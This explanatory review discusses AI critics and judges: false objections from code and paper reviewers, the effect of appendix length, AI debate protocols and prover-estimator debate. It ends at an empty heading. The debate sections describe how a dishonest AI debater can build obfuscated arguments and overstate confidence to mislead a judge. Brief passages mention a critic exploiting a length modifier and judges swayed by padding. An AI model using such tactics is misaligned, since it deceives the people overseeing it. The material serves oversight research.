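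With the full reward, the critic found a working counterexample for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%. Its verdicts on a mix of correct and faulty programs were 87.4% accurate, up from 71.4%. Three experienced programmers checked 400 of its written diagnoses and found 83% correct. Of the 65 incorrect ones, 37 alleged a bug in a program that had earned full marks, without a counterexample to prove it. The critic still made false objections, but most of them would have been easy to screen out by running the input it supplied. When a diagnosis came with a counterexample, the input broke the program 71.6% of the time if the diagnosis was correct and 10.3% of the time if it was incorrect or too vague to be useful.

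A counterexample can prove that a program is faulty, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it's correct. So the critic still had to judge when to accept a program without proof, and changing the reward could shift that judgment. When Deng and colleagues tested subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each false acceptance, the critic wrongly rejected 37% of correct programs on the harder problems, up from 23%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

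*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) extends the requirement for evidence beyond code. An objection counts only if the critic provides evidence that a verifier can check within a fixed budget, such as a violated constraint or an internal contradiction. The critic may also point to a specific gap, such as a major claim with no justification. Objections about gaps are harder to settle, for the same reason that mathematicians and AI verifiers disagree about omitted steps.

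When no such evidence is available, another model can still check each objection separately, as in DeepSeek's system. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one model propose errors in mathematical solutions and another decide whether each was substantial, minor or not real. The same model was much better at judging specific objections than whole solutions, scoring 0.90 on objections and 0.68 on solutions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

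They also compared methods at the same false rejection rate. When they allowed at most 5% of valid solutions to Putnam problems to be rejected, a vote among repeated whole-solution reviews rejected 38% of the invalid ones. Separating the two jobs raised this to 70%, and training the second model raised it to 90%. (All three figures are for gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it was fairly weak.)

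Longer solutions could still be at a disadvantage. The proposing model checks the whole solution for errors and then checks smaller and smaller pieces, so a longer solution can receive more proposed errors, and one confirmed error is enough for rejection. Suppose the second model wrongly confirms 1% of baseless proposals. A sound solution with two such proposals then has a 2% chance of rejection, and one with 20 has an 18% chance. If nine in ten sound solutions are short ones with two proposals and the rest are long ones with 20, the overall false rejection rate is 3.6%, which is within the 5% limit even though the verifier rejects 18% of the long, sound solutions.

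Other developers judge a critique by whether it leads to a better answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The second condition matters because a model may ignore a false objection and still give the right answer. *Sphinx* (2026) rewarded code reviews for covering items on a checklist, but penalized excessive length because longer reviews can cover more items by chance. The penalty counters the same tendency that CriticGPT's length modifier exploited.

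### Results by artifact length

A brief search found no study that breaks down a trained critic's false objections by the length of the work under review. Discussions of length in these papers usually concern the critic's own output. Deng and colleagues, for example, penalized unusually long responses during part of training to save computing time. When they applied the penalty throughout, the median response shrank from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, and the critic's success at finding counterexamples fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

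The closest evidence still comes from Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who found that length does little to reduce general-purpose models' accuracy at checking formal proofs. The best models stayed above 80% accuracy at every length up to 50 lines, but most of the proofs were short, so the results for long ones are uncertain. These models also weren't trained as critics, and training them with a reward could change how they respond to length.

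Developers could test this with data they already have. Deng and colleagues' benchmark includes about 300 programs that passed all the official tests, which they could sort by length to compare false rejection rates. Harder problems tend to need longer programs, so the fairest comparison would be between short and long correct solutions to the same problem.

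## AI reviews of research papers and their appendices

Machine-learning conferences limit the main text of a paper to about ten pages but usually let authors attach an appendix of any length, which they fill with proofs, experimental settings and extra results. A long appendix makes a paper more elaborate without changing its central claims, so it is useful for testing whether elaboration draws more objections. Those objections are often hard to verify because a paper can't be run like a program. Most studies of AI peer review therefore compare AI reviewers with human ones, who also make mistakes.

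### Where AI reviewers find weaknesses

In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 800 papers with appendices of at least 15 pages, 200 from each of four recent conferences on machine learning and language processing. They removed names and links, turned off web search, and asked four models to review each paper in its conference's style. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The prompt was two short sentences, like one a busy reviewer might write. The researchers then gave each model the paper and its own review, and asked it to name up to two sections that each weakness came from. They counted a weakness as appendix-related if either section was in the appendix.

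For comparison, they took one human review of each of 800 older papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had GPT-6.1 Sol trace the weaknesses in the same way. These papers had appendices of at least ten pages. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two.

| Share of weaknesses | Human reviews, ICLR 2021–24 | AI reviews, ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Involving the appendix | 8.4% | 62.0% |
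| Resting on the appendix alone | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| Combining appendix and main text | 4.0% | 47.8% |

Every AI review of an ICLR 2027 paper contained at least one appendix-related weakness, while only 159 of the 800 human reviews did.

A 15-page appendix behind a ten-page main text makes up 60% of the pages. If reviewers drew each objection from a single page chosen at random, at least 60% of objections would rest on the appendix alone. Only 14% of the AI reviewers' objections did. So the AI reviewers based objections on the appendix more often than people did, but less often than its share of the paper would predict.

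The human figure isn't a standard of good judgment either, because reviewers who skip an appendix can't object to anything in it. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) note in *PRAIB*, a benchmark of reviewing behavior, that reviewers generally have no duty to read appendices.

Most of the appendix-related weaknesses that AI reviewers raised drew on both the main text and the appendix, often by checking one against the other. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, an equation in the main text multiplied a term by T, while two appendix sections gave the term's weight as 1.0 without explaining the difference. Each number that an appendix repeats from the main text is another place where the paper can contradict itself. An objection to such a mismatch is correct, though it may be minor.

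The researchers also checked whether the software around the model caused the pattern. They had run the GPT models through Codex, a coding agent that shortens long outputs by dropping the middle. That alone could draw attention to the back of a paper. But when they gave 100 of the ICLR papers to GPT-6 Astra as plain text, as PDFs or through the ordinary web interface, more than half of the weaknesses it reported still involved the appendix.

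Fewer than 30% of the weaknesses reported by the older GPT-5 involved the appendix, compared with around 60–70% for the two newer GPT models. Ghosh and colleagues think the newer models give every line equal weight. Alternatively, the newer models may be better at checking the main text against the appendix. Equal weighting should produce many objections to the appendix alone, but those are a minority, so better cross-checking seems to explain more of the change.

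### What the objections are about

The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the appendix-related weaknesses by subject. These are the main categories:

| Subject | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 35.7% | 54.0% |
| Analysis | 13.5% | 25.2% |
| Results | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Presentation | 32.2% | 2.1% |
| Tables and figures | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Core idea | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Human reviewers often complained that the authors had moved essential material into the appendix, but AI reviewers almost never did. The AI reviewers instead asked for repeated runs, significance tests and confidence intervals, or suggested other explanations for a result.

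In Ghosh and colleagues' table, the core idea accounts for under 2% of appendix-related weaknesses, both for AI reviewers and for people. This doesn't support their conclusion that AI reviewers, unlike people, rarely engage with a paper's core contribution when they criticize its appendix. They could better argue that people make few appendix-related objections, which leaves more of the review for other matters.

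The gap is smaller in whole reviews. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with reviews by Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model. On average, 45% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised concerned concepts, framing or significance, compared with 38% of those the model raised. A larger share of the model's criticisms concerned procedure.

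An objection to an appendix can also be the most important one in the review, because theoretical papers usually have their proofs there. Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker found an invalid step in the first appendix of an optimal-control paper, and a human expert confirmed that the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The checker also reported that another paper gave the number of optimization steps as 500 on page 5 and 1,000 in a table on page 10. Both objections are true, but only the first would matter much to a decision about publication.

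### Appendix objections in human reviews

Human reviewers have begun to write more like the models. Appendix-related points made up 6.1% of the weaknesses in human ICLR reviews in 2024, 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. From 2020 to 2025, the share stayed between about 6% and 11%. The 2026 reviews came soon after the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers were copying points from AI models.

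About 38% of the posted weaknesses would have to be copied from a model for the overall share involving the appendix to reach 27.6%. This rough estimate assumes that 62% of copied weaknesses involve the appendix, as in the experiment, and that 6.1% of all others do.

The share of reviews written by AI could be lower, because AI reviews tend to list more weaknesses. AI would need to have written 24% of reviews if its reviews list twice as many, or 34% if they list only a fifth more. The smaller figure for extra weaknesses may be closer to the difference in posted reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) classed 15,899 ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated, and these averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for the rest.

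Both shares are believable, since a detector had flagged about a fifth of the previous year's reviews as fully AI-generated. But the evidence rests only on timing, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. Authors may also have changed what they put in their appendices.

### Extra objections or different ones

The share of weaknesses that concern the appendix can rise without the total number of weaknesses rising. A model that lists eight weaknesses for every paper would still list eight for a paper with a long appendix, but more of them would be about the appendix and fewer about the main text. Ghosh and colleagues report shares rather than totals. They didn't compare papers with long and short appendices or have the models review any paper with its appendix removed.

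Of every ten weaknesses in a review, on average one or two rest on the appendix alone, and removing the appendix would probably remove them. About five draw on both the appendix and the main text, and it's much harder to guess whether those would disappear. For example, a reviewer who reads in the appendix that the authors ran each experiment once may object that one run is too few. Without the appendix, the reviewer may object that the paper doesn't give the number of runs. Removing the appendix could therefore shorten a list of ten weaknesses by about six or not at all.

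Ghosh and colleagues also didn't judge whether the weaknesses were correct. They describe the requests for further tests as often valid, but this is an impression from reading examples. Their study therefore gives strong evidence about where current models look for faults, but none about whether the models' false-alarm rate is higher in appendices. They didn't look at the scores the models gave either.

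### Counting mistakes in published papers

Bianchi and colleagues checked whether objections were right. They limited their GPT-5 checker to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated table entries and contradictions, and told it to ignore novelty and writing quality. One model listed possible mistakes, and a second reviewed each and removed apparent false positives.

The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. The average rose at all three venues, including from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025 and from 5.0 to 5.5 at TMLR between 2022–23 and 2025.

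#### The first ten pages

Part of the increase at NeurIPS could come from much longer files, since the conference began requiring authors to put appendices in the main PDF only in 2024–25. Bianchi and colleagues therefore reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, the maximum length of the main text. They also told it that appendices might be missing and not to count this against the paper. Otherwise, it might have reported missing appendices as faults in place of the faults it had found in them.

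The average number of detected mistakes still rose, and so did the share of papers with at least one mistake serious enough to affect how readers interpret or use the results. The researchers didn't run this control on ICLR or TMLR papers, so longer appendices could explain the whole increase there.

Of the mistakes detected, 54% were mathematical. The first ten pages may hold more formulas than they used to, so also counting mistakes per formula would make the control stronger.

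#### Checking the checker

The researchers examined all 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%), which leaves an average of slightly less than one false objection per paper. They did this themselves, with the checker's claims in front of them, so they may have been too ready to agree. The 60 papers weren't typical, because the checker had reported at least one serious mistake in each.

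Even so, 83% is far better than the results in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, where the panel judged 67% of the objections to mathematics in machine-learning papers false. Restricting the critic to objective mistakes and filtering with a second model probably both helped. A critic's setup may therefore affect the number of false objections more than the paper's length does.

False objections alone probably can't explain the rise in reported mistakes at NeurIPS. If 83% of the 3.8 mistakes reported per paper in 2021 were real, that is about 3.2 real mistakes per paper. If that number of real mistakes had stayed the same in 2025, only 54% of the 5.9 reported per paper would have been real. Bianchi and colleagues don't give the confirmed share by year, but a fall that large would be surprising when the share across all years was 83%.

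Many of the false objections came from unusual notation or from software that misread the PDF. In one case, the software dropped a square root from a formula, and the checker reported the resulting expression as an error. Such mistakes can happen at any formula, so papers with more formulas should receive more false objections, even if the checker reads every page equally carefully.

The checker also missed many mistakes. The researchers made three altered copies of each of five of their own papers and planted six mistakes in each copy. The checker caught 60% of the 90 mistakes on average. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). If the 60% detection rate and the checker's 83.2% precision applied to all 2,500 papers, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60).

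### Errors that no system caught

Planted errors can also show which kinds of fault critics miss. Litvak first planted simple errors, but the models found nearly all of them. Litvak then made the test harder by deleting important passages as well as altering statements. One deletion removed a transformation that a meta-analysis needed, and another removed the explanation of how a study had calculated its main measure.

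Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors in the final version, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, while different models often found different ones. The table shows some of the results for the ten papers. The last column is the number of comments per planted error caught.

| System | Planted errors caught | Comments | Comments per error caught |
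|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

For the same papers, the system with the longest list of comments made more than five times as many as the system with the shortest. Comparing the number of objections to a short paper and a long one therefore requires using the same system for both, or the difference between systems could outweigh the effect of length. The unmatched comments weren't necessarily false, since the original papers had faults of their own.

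All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of these, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan in advance, and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these statements, readers can't tell whether the authors chose the analyses that gave the best results. Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the catch rate for omissions is unknown. But if an error's type didn't affect whether the systems missed it, it's unlikely that all seven would be omissions unless omissions made up most of the 100.

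#### Why missing material is harder to attack

A critic can find a false statement by checking it, but can notice a missing statement only if it knows the statement should be there. In the basic model, each claim added to a paper gives the critic another chance to object, and deleting a claim usually removes that chance, even when the deletion makes the paper worse. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which language models do badly at identifying what was removed from a document, even though they are given both the original and the edited version.

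AI reviewers constantly complain that things are missing, but something on the page often prompts the complaint. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a model objected that an appendix lacked significance tests and confidence intervals. If the appendix had left out the experiment, the model would have had no results to raise this objection about. Similarly, the steps on either side of a gap in a proof reveal the gap, which may be why strict proof verifiers object to omitted steps so often.

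Admitting a weakness also gives critics something to use. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, collected 500 papers that described their own limitations. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with those descriptions 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. In one case, the authors admitted that they had relied on a single AI judge, hadn't tested the largest models, had mostly used fixed settings and didn't fully understand why their method worked. GPT-4o listed all four as weaknesses. These objections were true, but a less candid paper with the same limitations might not have drawn them.

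Ye and colleagues also tested a far larger omission by giving three GPT-4o reviewing systems only the title, abstract and introduction of each paper. Without the methods and results, the systems' average scores fell only slightly, from 5.34 to 5.11, from 3.41 to 3.36 and from 5.82 to 5.76. Those systems are two years old, and current models would probably detect that most of a paper was missing. But Litvak's results show that 2026 models could still miss smaller gaps.

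### Higher scores for longer papers

Two studies found that AI reviewers gave longer papers higher scores. If longer papers gave the reviewers more to criticize, and those criticisms determined the score, longer papers should have scored lower. Ye and colleagues divided 1,000 papers into six groups by length and found that the share receiving a positive rating rose with length, most clearly for two of the three reviewing systems.

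*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a benchmark of 240 papers from 17 fields. On average, models gave longer papers higher scores, whether length was measured in tokens or page images. Human scores didn't follow this pattern at several lengths, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the longer papers were better.

But both results are correlations. Papers in different fields have different usual lengths, and a longer paper may contain experiments that answer a reviewer's likely doubts. The test with incomplete papers is more informative because it compares versions of the same paper. Adding everything after the introduction raised the average score by only 0.05 to 0.23 points. Length itself may therefore have little effect on scores, or the added material may have given the reviewers almost as much to criticize as to praise.

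A small change in average score can greatly change the share of positive ratings. In a related test, Ye and colleagues counted a rating as positive if it was 6 or more out of 10. If a system gave only 5s and 6s, raising its average by 0.23 would turn 23% of all its ratings from negative to positive. So the trend across the six groups could look steep even if longer papers scored only slightly higher.

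Gao and colleagues also tried removing the reference list, which shortens a paper without changing its argument. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap between AI and human scores shrank from 3.74 to 3.70 points when the model reasoned step by step, but grew from 3.26 to 3.37 when it scored the paper directly. This gives little support to the idea that length itself drives the scores.

Newer evidence suggests that the kind of material matters. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from four more recent models with human scores on 7,083 ICLR papers, adjusting for other features of the papers and their authors. All four models gave lower scores relative to people when papers had more formulas per 1,000 characters. Formulas give a critic a lot to check in little space, so a paper dense with them is elaborate in a way that a long paper may not be.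 This is only an association, and it doesn't show whether the models objected more to those papers or were right to score them lower.

### How more objections and higher scores can coexist

AI reviewers can list more faults than people in the same paper and still rate it more highly. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the versions that human reviewers had seen. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews, yet its average score was 6.8 and the human average was 4.3. (The researchers' method sorts concerns into strengths and weaknesses, so these counts may include some praise.)

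The same happens outside experiments, at least for scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped papers by the rating one human reviewer had given them. In every group, scores were substantially higher in fully AI-written reviews than in other human reviews. The AI scores also barely differed between the better papers and the worse ones.

Models write more praise as well as more criticism than human reviewers do. Żurawicki and colleagues counted an average of 10.2 weaknesses and 7.7 strengths in GPT-5's reviews, compared with 5.6 and 3.7 in human ones. The ratio of weaknesses to strengths was therefore slightly lower for GPT-5 (1.3) than for people (1.5).

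A long appendix could have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer adds 0.3 points for each strength and subtracts 0.1 for each minor weakness. If the reviewer praises two sets of extra experiments in the appendix and makes three complaints about missing confidence intervals, the list of weaknesses grows by three but the score rises by 0.3.

The score also depends heavily on instructions that have nothing to do with the paper. With a standard prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's scores in Qin and colleagues' study averaged 1.46 points higher than human scores. Guidance that stressed selectivity, including advice to choose the lower rating when undecided, reduced the gap to 0.20. But the correlation between the model's ranking of the papers and the human ranking rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

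The instructions given to an AI reviewer can change the number of weaknesses it lists just as much. Yang and colleagues' totals work out to 13.5 weaknesses per AI review with their standard prompt and 7.6 with one that emphasized importance, evidence and robustness, although the second figure comes from a sample of 600 papers. Human reviews averaged 6.9.

Even when people write the reviews, the number of weaknesses they list is a poor guide to the verdict. In the human reviews that Żurawicki and colleagues analyzed, rejected papers had an average of 5.9 weaknesses and accepted ones 5.2. A single fatal flaw can count more toward rejection than a dozen requests for clarification.

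Perhaps no single model shows both effects of length. The studies that linked longer papers to higher scores used models from 2024 and 2025. Most appendix-related objections come from models released in 2026, and the share was less than half as large for GPT-5. A model that cross-checks page 6 against page 25 might no longer give longer papers higher scores, or it might list twenty small mismatches and still recommend acceptance.

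## Long arguments in debate between AI systems

Most AI critics can list any number of objections without facing a rebuttal. In debate, a second model defends the work, and a judge who may know less than either model decides which one is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

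### The rules

In a debate, two models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards winning, and one model's win is the other's loss. The models choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either of them to lie.

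In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and never covers the beaches or the weather. A debater who abandons the line loses, so if Alice had responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won.

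A short debate can settle a long argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the opponent knows where the mistake is. The defender states what the first 50 steps establish, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They keep halving the part that contains the mistake, and after at most seven rounds the judge has a single step to check.

This also limits the number of objections. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who says that the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. If the lemma turns out to be sound, the objector loses, and can't switch to another lemma after saying that this was the first mistake. The objector therefore gets only one objection however long the proof is, though length can still affect who wins.

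The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say must be tested in each setting. They support it mostly with a proof about idealized debaters with unlimited computing power. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time, while the classifier recognized 59.4% of digits from random pixels. Neither program could misstate a pixel, so the experiment tested misleading selection of evidence, not long arguments.

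### Why extra steps can hurt an honest debater

Under these rules, a debater who exposes a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments wins, even if the opponent gave several. This rule is necessary because a short debate can examine only one argument.

But an honest debater with the right answer can make a mistake in arguing for it. If each step has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one grows from 10% with 10 steps to 63% with 100, just as it does for false alarms. The honest debater would lose that often to an opponent who finds every flaw. Irving and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their rule, and it gives an honest debater a reason to leave out any step the judge doesn't need.

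They do suggest ways to make the rule less harsh. Debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Each statement could also come from a different agent, so that later agents would have no reason to defend an earlier agent's honest mistake.

Stating confidence helps only if the scoring takes it into account. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever turns out to be closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore switched to a logarithmic scoring rule. Under such a rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

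### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. They call this an obfuscated argument, and they couldn't fix the problem. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a long, sound argument.

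For example, suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that a number is prime when it is the product of two different primes. Exactly one of those primes is smaller than the number's square root. The debater can divide the range up to the square root into 100 intervals and claim, for each one, that it contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but if the number is large enough, they have no practical way to tell which claim is false.

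Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They worry more about a general recipe, in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, defends each of these two claims in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. In the version they work out in formal logic, each round doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

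Suppose that an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the opponent has time to check five at random. The opponent has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 50 steps to have a 50% chance. If the judge initially considers a flawless argument and one with a single false step equally likely, five checks that find no error raise the probability that the argument is flawless from 50% to only 51%.

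This table shows how often the opponent exposes a flaw if the honest debater has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each step, the dishonest argument contains exactly one false step, and the opponent never misjudges a step.

| What the opponent checks | Honest, 10 steps | Honest, 100 steps | Dishonest, 10 steps | Dishonest, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
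| Five random steps | 5% | 5% | 50% | 5% |

If the opponent can check every step, adding steps hurts the honest debater and doesn't help the dishonest one. If the opponent can check only five steps, adding more makes no difference to the honest debater but cuts the dishonest debater's risk of losing by a factor of ten. In that case, the two debaters lose equally often at 100 steps, so the outcome doesn't show who was honest.

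False objections make this worse. If the opponent also objects to 1% of the sound steps it checks, five checks of a flawless argument produce a false objection about 5% of the time, which is as often as five checks of the flawed argument find the real flaw.

Random checks work much better when an argument doesn't depend on every step. If the conclusion fails only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are false, five checks have at least a 68% chance of finding a false step whenever it fails. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

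The evidence for obfuscated arguments in practice is suggestive but informal. Barnes and Christiano report that they could apparently construct one for every physics question they had been studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also looked for features that would distinguish these arguments from honest ones. Length didn't, because honest arguments could also be long, reaching about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out.

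### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim.

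The prover's score in each round depends on the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion and the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. If the two differ and the prover correctly predicted the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the gap. Otherwise it gains nothing or loses points. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

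If one step in a 100-step argument is false, the estimator can say that each step is 99% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, so the conclusion has no chance of being true. The step the prover contests will nearly always be true, so the estimator's 99% is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore earns almost nothing, even though nobody has located the flaw.

(The real protocol couldn't handle 100 subclaims at once. The estimator's work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and 32,768 for five, so a long argument has to be divided over several rounds.)

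Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation than the prover and whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. The procedure that constructs this estimator in their proof requires the true answers, so nobody could run it on a hard question. The theorem doesn't settle whether ordinary training would produce such an estimator.

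#### What an honest prover needs

To win reliably, an honest prover has to know the right answer to every subclaim that might come up. The argument also has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

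Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4, and doubling the number of studies in the same proportions doesn't change it. But if a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims, ρ is q, because in the worst case the errors never coincide and their probabilities add up. A chain of 100 necessary steps is therefore 25 times as sensitive as the drug claim, and adding steps makes it more sensitive.

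Stability also determines how much training the method needs. If each claim has q subclaims and the debate has d levels, an opponent who picks subclaims at random needs about q^d debates to catch one hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful training signal. With ten subclaims, two levels and a ρ of 4, that is about 16 debates instead of 100. If every step in a chain is necessary, ρ equals q and the advantage disappears.

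If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. It reduces false acceptances of long arguments but increases false rejections, and detailed mathematical proofs are the most likely to be wrongly rejected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

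The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't promise the right outcome on each one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) introduced another protocol, with guarantees that hold in the worst case. These guarantees are theorems, and theorems in this field need checking. The main theorem in an early version of the prover-estimator paper contained an error, which later members of the team found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

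In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

### How often critics find known flaws

An opponent who finds every flaw is also unrealistic. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions in fields such as medicine, science, mathematics and programming. Some solutions are correct, and experts have described or located the error in most of the flawed ones. Researchers can therefore check whether a critic identifies the actual flaw as well as whether it rejects the solution.

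One set resembles the position of an honest debater who makes a mistake. It contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with 40% of these arguments, and the human baseline was 26%. On a broader set that included arguments for wrong verdicts, the best model managed 77%. Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable answers. But the gap suggests that an honest debater's mistakes would escape notice more often than a dishonest debater's, which would make the one-flaw rule less harsh than the 63% figure implies. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably miss less.)

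Recchia and colleagues don't report results by length, but experts labelled every sentence in their law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language) solutions. A researcher could use these labels to check whether a critic's false-alarm rate per sentence rises towards the end of a solution. The solutions average only 10 to 13 sentences, so this test couldn't show what happens over 100 steps.

### How judges respond to reasoning

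A debate also fails if the judge can't recognize a good objection. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked AI judges to assess answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Despite the title, the main experiment varies whether the judge sees the reasoning, not how long it is. The results below are for 500 factual questions answered by the small model Qwen3-8B, which got 23% of them right. The percentages are recalculated as shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

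| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Seeing the reasoning led the weak judge to accept nearly everything. It helped Claude catch most of the wrong answers, but Claude also rejected far more of the right ones. Some of those right answers probably came with bad reasoning. If so, Claude treated them much as a judge following the one-flaw rule would. On grade-school mathematics, where 94% of answers were right, Claude rejected slightly fewer right answers when it saw the reasoning, 30% rather than 34%.

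Strong judges were not immune to persuasion either. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning made all the judges more willing to accept them.

Tu and colleagues also added four true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, such as a statement about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Of the answers being judged, 45% were right. GPT-4o accepted 49% of the answers without the added sentences, 39% with them at the end, and 18% with them at the start, so in the last case it must have rejected at least 59% of the right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24% to about 1%. Making the added sentences false lowered acceptance further for most judges, but making more of them false didn't consistently lower it more. With the sentences at the start, GPT-4o accepted 13% of answers when one of the four was false and 23% when all four were.

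The opposite happened when researchers padded programs with unused functions and Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient. Unused functions still look like part of a program, while a remark about the Earth's orbit is obviously out of place in an unrelated answer. A debater trying to win would pad an argument with material that looks relevant, so the result with unused functions may better predict how padding affects a debate.

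#### Longer arguments and AI judges

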